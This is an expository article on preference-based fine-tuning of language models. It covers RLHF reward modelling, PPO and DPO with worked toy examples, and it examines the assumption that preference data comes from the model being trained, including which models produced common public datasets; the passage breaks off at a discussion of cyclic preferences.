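# The assumption that RLHF preference data comes from the model being trained

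## How language models are tuned on preference comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for adjusting a language model using judgements about which of two responses is better. It suits tasks where people can easily tell which of two attempts is better but nobody can write a good scoring rule. Early work applied it to agents playing Atari games, and the release of ChatGPT in 2022 made it widely known. RLHF is now one part of post-training, which covers everything after a model's initial training on web text.

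In the standard description, the model about to be tuned writes both responses in each comparison. Many papers build this assumption into their theory, but many of the datasets in use contain responses from older versions of the model, other models or people. Whether the difference matters depends on where in the procedure the responses are used.

### From a prompt to a label

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example prompt "How can I improve my sleep quality?" A model that has had only its initial training just continues text, so it might follow the question with more questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes this. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict those responses one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

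The resulting SFT model assigns a probability to every possible response by multiplying the probabilities of the response's successive tokens. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, so a language model is a policy whose actions are whole responses. The notation π(y|x) means the probability of response y given prompt x.

The developers now sample two responses from the SFT model. One might be a single sentence about regular bedtimes and caffeine, and the other a structured plan with separate advice for tonight and for every day. An annotator, either a person or another language model, picks the plan. This adds one record to the dataset: the prompt x, the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l (for "win" and "lose"). According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe later models followed, used about 10,000 examples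 for SFT, 33,000 prompts for the comparisons and 31,000 prompts for the final reinforcement learning stage.

### Turning comparisons into scores

Annotators disagree with each other and with themselves, so the usual theory treats a label as a noisy reading of some underlying quality score, or reward, r(x,y). The Bradley-Terry model gives the noise a definite form:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x,y₁) / (exp r(x,y₁) + exp r(x,y₂)) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

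Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to both does not change it.

Suppose the sleep prompt has only three possible responses: A, a dismissive one-liner; B, the sentence on bedtimes; and C, the plan. Suppose also that their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Annotators prefer C to B with probability σ(1), about 73%, and C to A with probability σ(2), about 88%.

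Nobody observes these rewards, so developers train a reward model r_φ to estimate them. It is typically a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises the average, over the dataset, of

L_R = −log σ(r_φ(x,y_w) − r_φ(x,y_l))

If the reward model currently gives B a score of 0.4 and C a score of 0.9, it assigns the observed label a probability of σ(0.5), or 62%, and the loss is 0.47 (all logarithms here are natural). Widening the gap between the scores lowers the loss on this record but raises it on a record in which another annotator chose B. With enough labels, the fitted gap settles near the true one.

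### Reward minus a penalty for drifting

The scores then become a target for the policy. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to maximise

J(π_θ) = (average of r(x,y) over responses y sampled from π_θ) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The second term, the KL penalty, measures how far π_θ has moved from a fixed reference policy π_ref, usually the SFT model, by averaging log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses sampled from π_θ. The coefficient β sets the penalty's weight. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the responses it learned from, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

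Suppose the SFT model produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and β = 1. The unchanged SFT model has an average reward of 0.7 and no penalty, so J = 0.70. A policy that always answers with C has a reward of 2 and a penalty of log 5 ≈ 1.61, so J ≈ 0.39, which is worse than the SFT model. A modest shift in the probabilities to 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35 gives J ≈ 0.93.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the classic way to climb this objective. It works in a loop:

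1. Sample responses to a batch of prompts from the current policy.
2. Score each one with the reward model and subtract β log(π_θ/π_ref). With the shifted policy above, a sampled C has an adjusted reward of 2 − log(0.35/0.20) ≈ 1.44.
3. Compare the result with what a second learned network, the critic, predicted. The difference is the "advantage".
4. Raise the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lower that of tokens with a negative one.

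PPO also limits how much a single batch can change the policy. It computes the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the response was written, and clips that ratio to a band such as 0.8 to 1.2. Once a favoured token's ratio passes the top of the band, raising it further does not improve the objective. After training on the batch, the loop starts again with fresh samples.

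### The same objective without the loop

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. There is no separate reward model and no sampling during training. It follows from the fact that the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy π\* takes the reference policy and multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The normalising term Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To see that this is the optimum, substitute it into the objective, which for a given prompt becomes

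J(π_θ) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π\*)

Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So J is largest when π_θ = π\*. In the toy case, Z is about 2.79, π\* gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, and J reaches log Z ≈ 1.03. The optimum depends strongly on β. At β = 0.1 it would put more than 99.9% on C, and at β = 10 it would barely differ from the SFT model.

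For a real language model this formula is of little direct use, because Z(x) runs over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues turn it around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The awkward term is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone. Two responses to the same prompt share it, and the Bradley-Terry probability contains only the difference of their rewards, so it cancels:

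P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ(β log(π\*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π\*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

In the toy example, the log-ratio is 0.973 for C and −0.027 for B. Each is below the true reward by the same amount, log Z ≈ 1.027, so their difference is exactly 1, equal to the difference between the true rewards.

What remains is to put the trainable policy π_θ in the place of the unknown π\* and fit it by maximum likelihood, just as for the reward model. The DPO loss on one record is

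L_DPO = −log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

For the record in which C beat B, again with β = 1, training starts from π_θ = π_ref, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. After the shift to 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35, the log-ratio for C is log(0.35/0.20) ≈ 0.56 and the one for B is still zero, so the loss falls to −log σ(0.56) ≈ 0.45.

On this single record, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew. Disagreement among the labels limits how large the gap should get. If 73% of annotators choose C and 27% choose B, the average loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0, falls to its minimum of 0.58 at a gap of 1, and rises to 0.66 at a gap of 2.

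Each update pushes the log-probability of y_w up and that of y_l down, weighted by the probability of the wrong order under the policy's implied rewards. That weight is 0.50 at the start of the example and 0.36 after the shift.

### Four distributions that are easy to confuse

| Name | Symbol | What it is | During training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data policy | μ | Whatever produced the responses in the comparisons: one model, a pool of models, or people | Fixed until somebody collects new responses |
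| Reference policy | π_ref | The model from which the KL penalty measures distance | Usually fixed |
| Current policy | π_θ | The model in training | Changes at every update |
| Optimal policy | π\* | The best possible policy for a given reward, β and π_ref | Changes only if one of those three does |

In the sleep example, the SFT model has three of these roles: it wrote the responses, it anchors the penalty, and it is the starting point of π_θ. This is the standard description, and it explains why writers can substitute one symbol for another without noticing. But π_θ differs from the other two after a single update, and with a downloaded dataset, μ differs from π_ref before training begins. In the DPO paper's outline of the method, the responses are sampled from π_ref, but the paper's summarisation and dialogue experiments reused comparisons between other models' responses.

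The data policy and the reference policy can also diverge during training. Some methods collect new responses from the partly trained model but keep the original SFT model as the reference for the penalty. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BPO*, argue against this and reset π_ref to the latest data policy each time they collect new responses.

### Online is not the same as on-policy

Training is online if it uses responses sampled during training, and offline if it uses a fixed dataset. Data are on-policy if they come from the model being trained, and off-policy if they come from any other source. *BPO*, by Xu and colleagues, distinguishes online from on-policy training by F, the number of times annotators label new responses during T updates. Training is offline when F = 1, online when F is greater than 1, and on-policy throughout only when F = T, with new responses labelled at every update.

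Much of current practice lies between those ends. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple case in which the model generates several mini-batches of responses at once, say four batches of 512, and training then makes one update on each. The first update is fully on-policy, since the model has not changed since it wrote the responses. By the fourth, the model has been updated three times, so the data are online but slightly off-policy.

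Large systems deliberately train on responses from older versions of the model, because generating responses and training at the same time on separate machines is faster than alternating between the two. *DORA* (2026), one such system, limits how many versions the model that generates a response can be behind the model being trained. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) reports stable training with on-policy losses when the generating machines receive new weights every one to four steps, and describes the result as approximately on-policy.

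Whether a dataset is on-policy therefore depends on when in training it is used. A fixed dataset sampled from the starting checkpoint is on-policy at the start of the training round and off-policy at every update after the first. People who call a preference dataset on-policy often mean only that it was on-policy at the start. The term is sometimes used more loosely still. Lambert applies it to the comparisons for Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, because some of the responses came from the model being trained, mixed with responses from a larger pool of models.

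The choice of algorithm does not determine whether preference data comes from the model being trained. A survey, *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), classifies RLHF with a reward model as "online" and DPO as "offline", but acknowledges that the field has no agreed definition of these terms. The DPO loss works on any preference pairs. Online DPO samples two responses from the current policy, uses a reward model to rank them, and applies the same loss. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) notes that an offline algorithm with a repeatedly updated stream of data is in effect an online one.

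PPO involves two sets of responses. The model being trained generates new samples throughout training, but the comparisons used to train the reward model may be old and may come from a different model. Some researchers therefore count RLHF with a fixed reward model as offline. The claim that PPO "uses on-policy data" is true of the samples but may not be true of the preference data.

The two methods also apply the KL penalty to different responses. PPO estimates it on responses the current policy has just generated. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that these include responses unlike any in the preference dataset. The shifted toy policy produces A in 35% of samples, and each time A's log-ratio enters the adjusted reward. Ordinary offline DPO never estimates a KL divergence. It uses β only to multiply the log-ratios of responses in the dataset.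 If the dataset compares only B with C, the loss has no term for A and doesn't directly limit how A's probability changes.

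## What the assumption says and what preference datasets contain

The assumption that "the model being tuned wrote the responses" can have four different meanings in papers. They differ in which model must have written the responses and in how far the data policy μ may depart from that model.

- In the reference version, both responses in each comparison are independent samples from the reference policy, so μ = π_ref.
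- In the current-policy version, both responses at every update are fresh samples from π_θ as it stands at that update, so μ changes at every step.
- In the coverage version, the responses may come from any distribution μ, as long as μ gives enough probability to the responses that matter. One way to make this exact is to require π(y|x)/μ(y|x) ≤ C for every prompt and response, where π is the policy whose quality the theory is supposed to guarantee and C is a fixed number.
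- In the family version, the author is a close relative of the model in training, such as an earlier checkpoint or another model in the same series.

The sleep example shows how the versions differ. The SFT model is both the data policy and the reference policy, so the reference version holds throughout training, while the current-policy version holds only for the first update. If π is the optimal policy at β = 1, it gives the structured plan a probability of 0.53, compared with 0.2 under the SFT model. The ratios for the other two responses are below 1, so the coverage version holds with any bound of 2.65 or more. If a different model had supplied the responses and had written the structured plan once in a thousand attempts, the ratio would be about 530. If it never wrote the plan, no finite bound would be large enough. The family version has no numerical test, and people can reasonably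 disagree about whether it holds.

### How papers word the assumption

Rafailov and colleagues use the reference version of the assumption in their outline of DPO. The first step is "Sample completions y₁, y₂ ∼ π_ref(· | x) for every prompt x", and humans then label the completions. They add that in practice people would rather reuse public datasets than collect new ones. They write that "the preference datasets are sampled using π^SFT", so they set π_ref to the SFT model whenever it is available.

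The two passages differ in the order of events. In the outline, the reference policy produces the data, whereas in practice the developer starts with the data and looks for a reference policy to match. That works if a single SFT model generated the responses in the dataset and the developer can obtain that model. The first condition fails for both of the human-labelled datasets in the DPO paper's experiments.

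*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) still uses the reference version, defining preference data as two outputs sampled from π_ref and shown to an agent, typically a person. The paper also extends the KL penalty to several reference models, which makes the definition harder to apply. The penalty pulls the policy towards a normalised geometric average of the reference models, while a dataset pooled from the same models follows their ordinary average. Suppose one model writes the plan half the time, another writes it 2% of the time, and both otherwise write the sentence on bedtimes. An equal pool of their responses contains the plan 26% of the time, while the geometric average gives it 12.5%. So even if the reference models wrote all the data, μ would not equal the combined reference policy.

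*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) uses μ for the policy that generates the data, which it calls the "behavior policy", and π_ref for the anchor of the penalty. It introduces IPO (identity preference optimization), a relative of DPO whose objective depends on μ because it rewards a response for being preferred to samples from μ. The paper's uniqueness theorem assumes that μ and π_ref have the same support, meaning that they give non-zero probability to the same responses. This is a weak form of the coverage version of the assumption. A language model's output layer never assigns a token exactly zero probability, so two models with the same vocabulary formally satisfy the condition even if one would practically never write what the other writes. The paper is inconsistent about the two policies in the sentence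 that introduces the pairs, where it samples both responses from μ but describes them as "generated independently by the reference policy".

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) notes that earlier works disagree about μ. Some take it to be the same distribution as π_ref, for which the paper cites DPO, and others let it be a different offline distribution, for which it cites IPO among others. The paper defines coverage using the general ratio π/μ but sets μ = π_ref for its theorems, so their condition is a bound on π/π_ref. Anyone applying the result to a downloaded dataset has to replace π_ref with μ in that ratio, because a policy can be close to its reference and still produce responses that are rare in the data.

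The current-policy version is uncommon as an assumption about a fixed dataset, and mostly describes algorithms that keep sampling, such as online DPO.

Lambert writes that preference data should be on-policy "with respect to the previous checkpoint(s)" of the training process, but adds that practitioners use the term more loosely than in reinforcement learning, to mean data from the current family of models. He reasons that different models have different patterns in their output, so comparisons between responses from a closely related model are more robust. He concedes that the need for such data is "not well documented", and points to the repeated collection rounds behind Llama 2 and early Claude models as indirect support.

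### Fine-tuning on the preferred responses first

Rafailov and colleagues propose a substitute for cases where the SFT model behind a dataset is unavailable. The developer fine-tunes an available model on the preferred responses in the dataset, choosing π_ref to maximise the average of log π(y_w|x). DPO then starts from that model and also uses it as the reference. They say this helps reduce the shift between the true reference distribution and the π_ref that DPO uses. In their dialogue experiment, they applied this method to Pythia-2.8B, an off-the-shelf open model.

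The procedure does bring the reference policy closer to the data. But a model that imitates the preferred responses imitates the winners of the comparisons, and μ produced the losers as well. Suppose an unavailable model wrote the responses to the sleep prompt with the usual probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and annotators chose between two independent samples. The probability that the preferred response is C is

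2 × 0.2 × (0.5 σ(2) + 0.3 σ(1) + 0.2 σ(0)) ≈ 0.30

The factor of 2 accounts for C being either of the two samples, and the bracket averages its chance of winning over the possible opponents. The same sum gives 0.35 for A and 0.34 for B, so perfect fine-tuning on the preferred responses would produce a reference policy of 0.35, 0.34 and 0.30, compared with 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 for the missing model. This fine-tuning would already make some of the improvement that preference training is meant to produce, and the KL penalty would then measure distance from the improved model.

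The difference affects explanations of how DPO behaves. Practitioners often see the probability of the preferred responses fall during DPO training, which is odd for a loss that pushes them up. *From r to Q* (2024) explains the fall with an identity:

(average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses y sampled from π_ref) = −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The right-hand side is zero at the start of training and negative once the policy differs from the reference, so the log-probability of responses typical of the reference policy must fall on average. If π_ref was fine-tuned on the preferred responses, those are the typical ones, and their log-probability must fall. Experiments with Pythia 2.8B on summarisation fit this account. With SFT before DPO, the log-ratios of both preferred and rejected responses declined, whereas without SFT the log-ratios of preferred responses stayed above zero.

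Song and colleagues object to the argument's premise that the preferred responses alone follow the same distribution as π_ref. They consider it more realistic to equate π_ref with μ, the source of both responses in a pair, because the natural way to collect labels is to have the reference policy generate the pairs. They also allow for the more general case where the dataset contains only some of the responses that π_ref could produce.

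In the toy case at β = 2, the optimal policy raises the log-probability of the preferred responses by 0.04 on average if both responses came from π_ref, but lowers it by 0.08 if π_ref matches the preferred responses alone. At β = 1 the average falls under both assumptions, so you can't tell from a falling curve in a training log which one is true. The objection seems right about general practice, where many developers start from a ready-made SFT model. *From r to Q* is more defensible for the specific recipe in the DPO paper, which deliberately matches π_ref to the preferred responses.

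### Who wrote the public comparisons

The summarisation data come from Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an OpenAI project that trained models to summarise Reddit posts. According to their published breakdown, they sampled summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, various baselines and the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts. They write, "We didn't have a systematic plan for which policies to sample from". Rafailov and colleagues describe the comparisons more simply, as gathered on samples from a different but similarly trained SFT model.

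Their final reward models used 64,709 comparisons. Adding up the counts for each pair of sources gives the following picture:

- 28,242 comparisons (44%) include a human-written summary.
- 14,680 (23%) include a summary from a policy that PPO had already trained.
- 26,831 (41%) pair two samples from the same source. The rest pair two different sources.
- 1,051 (1.6%) pair two samples from the final 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, which is the starting point for the final PPO policy of that size.

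The reference version requires both responses to come from one policy, so 59% of these records cannot satisfy it for any model. The most common single source is an earlier supervised model, with 11,346 pairs, so choosing that model as π_ref would match only 18% of the data.

The source of a pair also affects how reliable its label is. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when comparing two high-temperature samples (drawn with extra randomness) from a single PPO policy, and about 80% of the time when comparing a supervised model's sample with a human-written summary. Responses from one policy tend to be alike, so the pairs that best fit the assumption can also be the hardest to judge.

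For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) data and attributed the responses to "a large (although unknown) language model". *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) lists three classes of model, nearly all with 52 billion parameters. 86,000 comparisons came from a context-distilled model, which behaves much like a plain language model prompted with examples of helpful, honest and harmless dialogue. Another 54,000 used rejection sampling, in which that model writes several candidates, usually 16, and a preference model selects among them. The last 22,000 came from a series of RLHF models that Anthropic updated roughly weekly for about five weeks. The two responses crowdworkers saw at each turn could come from different models.

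HH is further complicated by its use of conversations, which typically contain about four comparisons each. After each comparison, the worker continued the dialogue from the response they had picked, so from the second comparison on, the prompt x includes text that Anthropic's models wrote. In the red-teaming part, workers tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful response, so those conversations became more harmful as they continued. When a developer trains another model on HH, both the earlier assistant turns and the responses being compared come from Anthropic's models. None of the four versions deals with this, because all of them take the prompt as given.

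*UltraFeedback* (2023) replaced human annotators with GPT-4, which scored four completions for each prompt. To turn such scores into comparisons, Lambert writes, people usually take the highest-rated completion as the preferred response and pair it with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. This also departs from the theory, because the preferred response is the best of four samples, while Azar and colleagues assume two independent samples from μ. The mismatch remains even if one treats all the models that wrote the completions as a single policy.

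Two other sources often mentioned are HelpSteer3-Preference and Arena. NVIDIA released HelpSteer3-Preference in 2025 as part of the series that Lambert calls the largest recent release of human preference data for models. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website where users compare two models' answers and vote for one or declare a tie.

| Dataset | Who wrote the responses | Who labelled them | Reference version | Family version |
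|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarisation | Reddit users and many OpenAI policies | Contractors trained by OpenAI | For at most 18% of records, whichever model is π_ref | For OpenAI's models of that series, on the 56% without human text |
| Anthropic HH | Successive Anthropic models, nearly all 52B | Crowdworkers | For the context-distilled model, on its own 86,000 comparisons | For Anthropic's models of that series |
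| UltraFeedback | Models available in 2023, four completions per prompt | GPT-4 | Not for any later model | Only for relatives of the models in the pool |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Language models | Human annotators | Not for a model that wrote none of the responses | Only for relatives of the models that wrote them |
| Arena votes | Two models per vote | Users of the website | Not for a vote between two different models | Only for relatives of both models |

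The table leaves out the current-policy version of the assumption, which no fixed dataset satisfies for long. It also leaves out coverage, which depends on the policy being trained and so can't be determined from a list of the sources of a dataset's responses.

### A common case: Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback

Song and colleagues derived their theorems assuming μ = π_ref. For their chat experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta released in 2024, on UltraFeedback. This is a common way to test a new preference method and also a good test of the assumption.

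The reference version of the assumption is false here. UltraFeedback appeared in 2023, before Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the model wrote none of the responses. The current-policy version is false for the same reason, starting with the first update.

Whether the family version of the assumption holds depends on how broadly "family" is defined. No Llama 3 model could have contributed. If the family includes earlier Llama generations, some of the responses might qualify, but a pair qualifies only if models from the family wrote both responses. Models in a family that broad may not write much alike, and that similarity was Lambert's reason for caring about the family.

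Coverage is harder to settle because it depends on how probable the trained Llama model's responses would be under the models that wrote UltraFeedback. Measuring this would require sampling from the trained model and scoring the samples under every model in the pool, which is possible only if those models expose their probabilities. Anyone can download Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compute how probable the UltraFeedback responses are under it, but that measures the reverse. The coverage ratio is probably finite, for the same reason that applies to the support condition in IPO, but the data's origin does not prevent it from being enormous.

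Two versions clearly fail, one fails if read strictly, and whether the last holds is unknown. DPO still ran without any obvious breakdown. Song and colleagues report that it raised the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of chat responses, from 26.0 to 28.4. The average score on MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations, fell from 8.10 to 7.75. They did not run the same training on Llama's own responses, so their results don't show whether the source of the data caused either change. They do show that DPO can improve some measures even when an assumption about μ is false.

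The DPO paper's workaround would mean fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback's preferred responses before starting DPO. This would move π_ref towards the better answers in the pool, but it would also partly overwrite what the model learned in Meta's post-training. Pythia-2.8B did not have this problem because it had had no such training.

### What "off-policy" refers to

Because the versions differ, writers can label the same data differently. If a developer samples pairs from the SFT model just before preference tuning, the dataset is on-policy in Lambert's softer usage, since the responses come from the previous checkpoint. Song and colleagues call it offline and reserve "on-policy" for what PPO generates during training. By the strict standard, the pairs are off-policy after one update.

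*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) categorizes the data differently again. It lists as an advantage of DPO-like methods that their training responses can come from any distribution, including "a mix of offline, off-policy, and on-policy data". In the usual reinforcement learning sense, a dataset from another model is both offline and off-policy, so listing the two separately implies a narrower meaning for "off-policy", presumably samples from an earlier state of the model in training. A reader who takes the term in that narrow sense could conclude that evidence about slightly stale samples also applies to UltraFeedback, whose responses may come from entirely different models.

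"Online" is also used inconsistently. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between sending large batches of comparisons to their labellers and retraining their models on everything collected so far, and they called this the offline setting. Anthropic followed much the same cycle, giving crowdworkers freshly trained models about once a week, but called the resulting data online. The HH subset collected this way is still named "Helpful-online". *Leftover Lunch* (2023), a study of offline reinforcement learning, uses it as part of a fixed dataset for LLaMA-7B, a Meta model that generated none of it.

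## When the source of the responses matters in theory

Under ideal conditions, reward modelling and DPO reach the same final policy whatever the source of the responses, so the data policy μ does not have to equal the reference policy π_ref. These conditions are hard to meet, and how the source matters depends on which of them fails.

### Why the source can be irrelevant

Take a single prompt and write p\*(y ≻ y′) for the true probability that an annotator prefers y to y′. Let w(y,y′) be the share of comparisons that pair y with y′. With unlimited data, the reward model's loss is the sum over all pairs of

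w(y,y′) · [−p\*(y ≻ y′) log σ(r(y) − r(y′)) − p\*(y′ ≻ y) log σ(r(y′) − r(y))]

The data policy affects only the weights w. The bracket for a pair is smallest when the fitted probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)) equals p\*(y ≻ y′). If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with true reward r\*, setting r = r\* minimises every bracket at once, so the loss has the same minimiser for any positive weights.

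In the sleep example, if the SFT model writes the responses, 12% of pairs compare B with C. Another model would produce a different percentage, but the fitted rewards would still be 0, 1 and 2, up to a constant.

DPO minimises the same loss with β log(π_θ/π_ref) in place of r. At the minimum, this term equals r\* plus a constant, so π_θ equals the optimal policy π\*. For the sleep prompt, any μ that produces all three responses gives the same π\* as before. The derivation uses π_ref only in the KL penalty, so the data doesn't have to come from π_ref.

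Azar and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a different way. They consider an objective that rewards a response for its average log-odds of beating a draw from μ, minus the usual KL penalty. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of y beating y′ are r(y) − r(y′), so the average over draws from μ is r(y) minus the average reward of μ. That average reward is the same for every y, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. Against the SFT model, whose average reward is 0.7, C scores 1.3 and B scores 0.3. Against a stronger model with an average reward of 1.9, they score 0.1 and −0.9, so the gap is still 1.

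The argument depends on five premises:

- Annotators' choices depend only on the prompt and the two responses, and not on which policy produced them.
- Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, so one score per response explains every choice probability.
- The model family can express the true reward or, for DPO, the policy that corresponds to it.
- Data is unlimited and training finds the minimum of the loss.
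- The comparisons include every response that matters and connect them all. A need not meet C directly if both meet B.

If a response never appears in the data, the loss does not constrain its score, and coverage theorems describe how much harm that can do. The other premises can fail even when μ gives every response some probability.

### Limited data and the choice of loss

With finite data, the source affects the precision of the estimate. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 comparisons for the sleep prompt, each between two independent samples. The SFT model would supply about 1,200 comparisons of B with C, and the estimated gap between them would have a standard error of about 0.05. If the data policy wrote A 98% of the time and B and C 1% each, only about two comparisons would be of B with C. Most of the evidence about their gap would then come indirectly from comparisons with A, and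 the standard error would rise to about 0.27. Both estimates centre on the true gap of 1, so more labels would make up for the lost precision.

Real datasets usually have one label per pair, so there may be no disagreement between labels to limit the fitted reward gap. Azar and colleagues point out that DPO can then drive the probability of the losing response to zero, however large β is. They suggest that standard RLHF is more robust because in practice its reward models don't fit such labels perfectly.

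Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, prove a bound that shows how the data and the loss each contribute to the error. They assume "realizability": a single policy π\* in the family gives the best possible prediction for every pair separately. This makes π\* independent of the distribution of the responses. If the average loss of a trained policy π is within ε of the minimum, then, averaged over prompts,

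KL(π\* ‖ π) ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + (e^R/2) · (Cε/c)

Here ε shrinks as the dataset grows. The constant C measures coverage: the squared error in the policy's log-probabilities, after centring, is on average at most C times as large on responses from π\* as on responses in the data. R bounds the difference between the log-ratios of two responses, and c is the curvature of the loss, meaning how steeply it rises as the policy moves away from π\*. A poor data source raises C, so ε has to be smaller for the same guarantee, but it does not change the policy that training approaches. (In the paper's own notation, μ is the policy in the denominator of the log-ratio, usually π_ref, and D_y is the data policy.)

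The bound favours losses with high curvature. DPO's logistic loss flattens as the gap between two responses grows, so its c falls exponentially with R. The squared loss in IPO has the same curvature everywhere. Agarwal and colleagues tested both on Reddit summarisation with a 770-million-parameter T5 language model, and had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare the results with the initial model's summaries. Performance with the logistic loss peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while performance with the squared loss peaked at about the same time and stayed there. By the end, the average difference in log-ratios was about 73 with the logistic loss and about 5 with the squared loss, and the estimated curvatures were 0.00066 and 2.0 respectively.

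These figures agree with the theory about the direction of the effect. But the bound gives no useful numerical guarantee for the logistic run, because with R = 73 its last term falls below 1 only if ε is below about 10⁻³⁵. The experiment varied the loss and the policy in the denominator but not the source of the responses, so it is evidence only about the choice of loss.

The squared loss also needs a different form of realizability. For the logistic loss, Bradley-Terry preferences and a rich enough family are sufficient. For the squared loss, the probability of preferring y to y′ has to be 0.5 + (r(y) − r(y′))/2, which is linear in the reward difference instead of logistic. Agarwal and colleagues concede that this is less realistic. The squared loss is more stable, but when this assumption fails, its target can again depend on the data.

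### A model family that cannot express the reward

DPO can only fit rewards of the form β log(π_θ/π_ref) for policies π_θ that the model can represent. If none of these equals the true reward, no setting of the parameters minimises the loss on every pair, and training has to compromise. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO then picks the implicit reward that minimises

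sum over pairs of n(y,y′) · KL(true preference probability ‖ fitted preference probability)

where n(y,y′) is the number of times annotators compared the pair. When the true reward is available, the sum can reach zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise the counts decide which errors are cheap.

Their counterexample has three responses whose rewards are one point apart, so it applies to the sleep prompt. The reference policy gives A, B and C a probability of one third each. The model has a single adjustable number, θ, and produces A, B and C with probabilities proportional to 1, e^θ and e^(−θ). It can therefore raise the probability of B relative to A only by lowering that of C relative to A, although both should rise.

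Suppose a data policy writes A and B 49.5% of the time each and C 1% of the time. Most comparisons between different responses are then between A and B, and annotators favour B. At β = 1, DPO converges to θ ≈ 0.83, which gives B a probability of 61%, lowers the probability of the best response, C, from 33% to 12%, and reduces the average true reward from 1 to 0.85. If the data policy instead writes all three equally often, DPO converges to θ ≈ −0.43, which raises C's probability to 48% and the average true reward to 1.17.

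The two datasets differ only in how often each response appears. Both are unlimited, contain every response, and have perfect Bradley-Terry labels. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage is not sufficient for DPO to find the optimal policy. Their reference policy gives every response a probability of a third, so no policy can make a response more than three times as likely, yet DPO can still make the policy worse.

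The paper's general setup samples the pairs from π_ref, but its counterexample sets the counts separately. A uniform reference policy would produce each of the three pairs equally often, and DPO would then improve the average reward, as in the second calculation. So the reversal in this example requires μ to differ from π_ref. The reference version of the assumption therefore has some practical value here, even though the ideal derivation doesn't need it. It isn't a general guarantee, because with a different small family or reference policy, DPO could reach a bad compromise even on pairs sampled from that reference policy.

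RLHF with a separate reward model avoids this failure if the reward model is accurate. The policy still has only one adjustable number, θ, but keeping θ = 0 incurs no penalty, so the optimal policy cannot have a lower average reward than the starting policy. But the reward model may be inaccurate, because it is also chosen from a limited family and fitting it involves the same kind of compromise.

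The problem is less severe for a large language model than for the one-parameter model, because billions of parameters let it fit most individual comparisons. But it still cannot set the probability of every possible response independently, and changing the probability of one response tends to change those of similar ones. How often this matters in practice has to be measured.

Gopalan and colleagues offer some indirect evidence with AuxDPO, a variant that adds an adjustable correction to the implicit reward of each training response. It allows only corrections that would leave the optimal RLHF policy unchanged. After AuxDPO training on UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39.3% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 25.4% before training with either method. The improvement is consistent with their diagnosis, but the corrections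 might help for other reasons, and the experiment did not compare different policies for generating the data.

### Preferences that no single score can reproduce

A richer model does not help if the labels violate Bradley-Terry. Suppose annotators prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, each with probability 0.8. No scores can reproduce this cycle, because a would have to score above b, b above c, and c above a.

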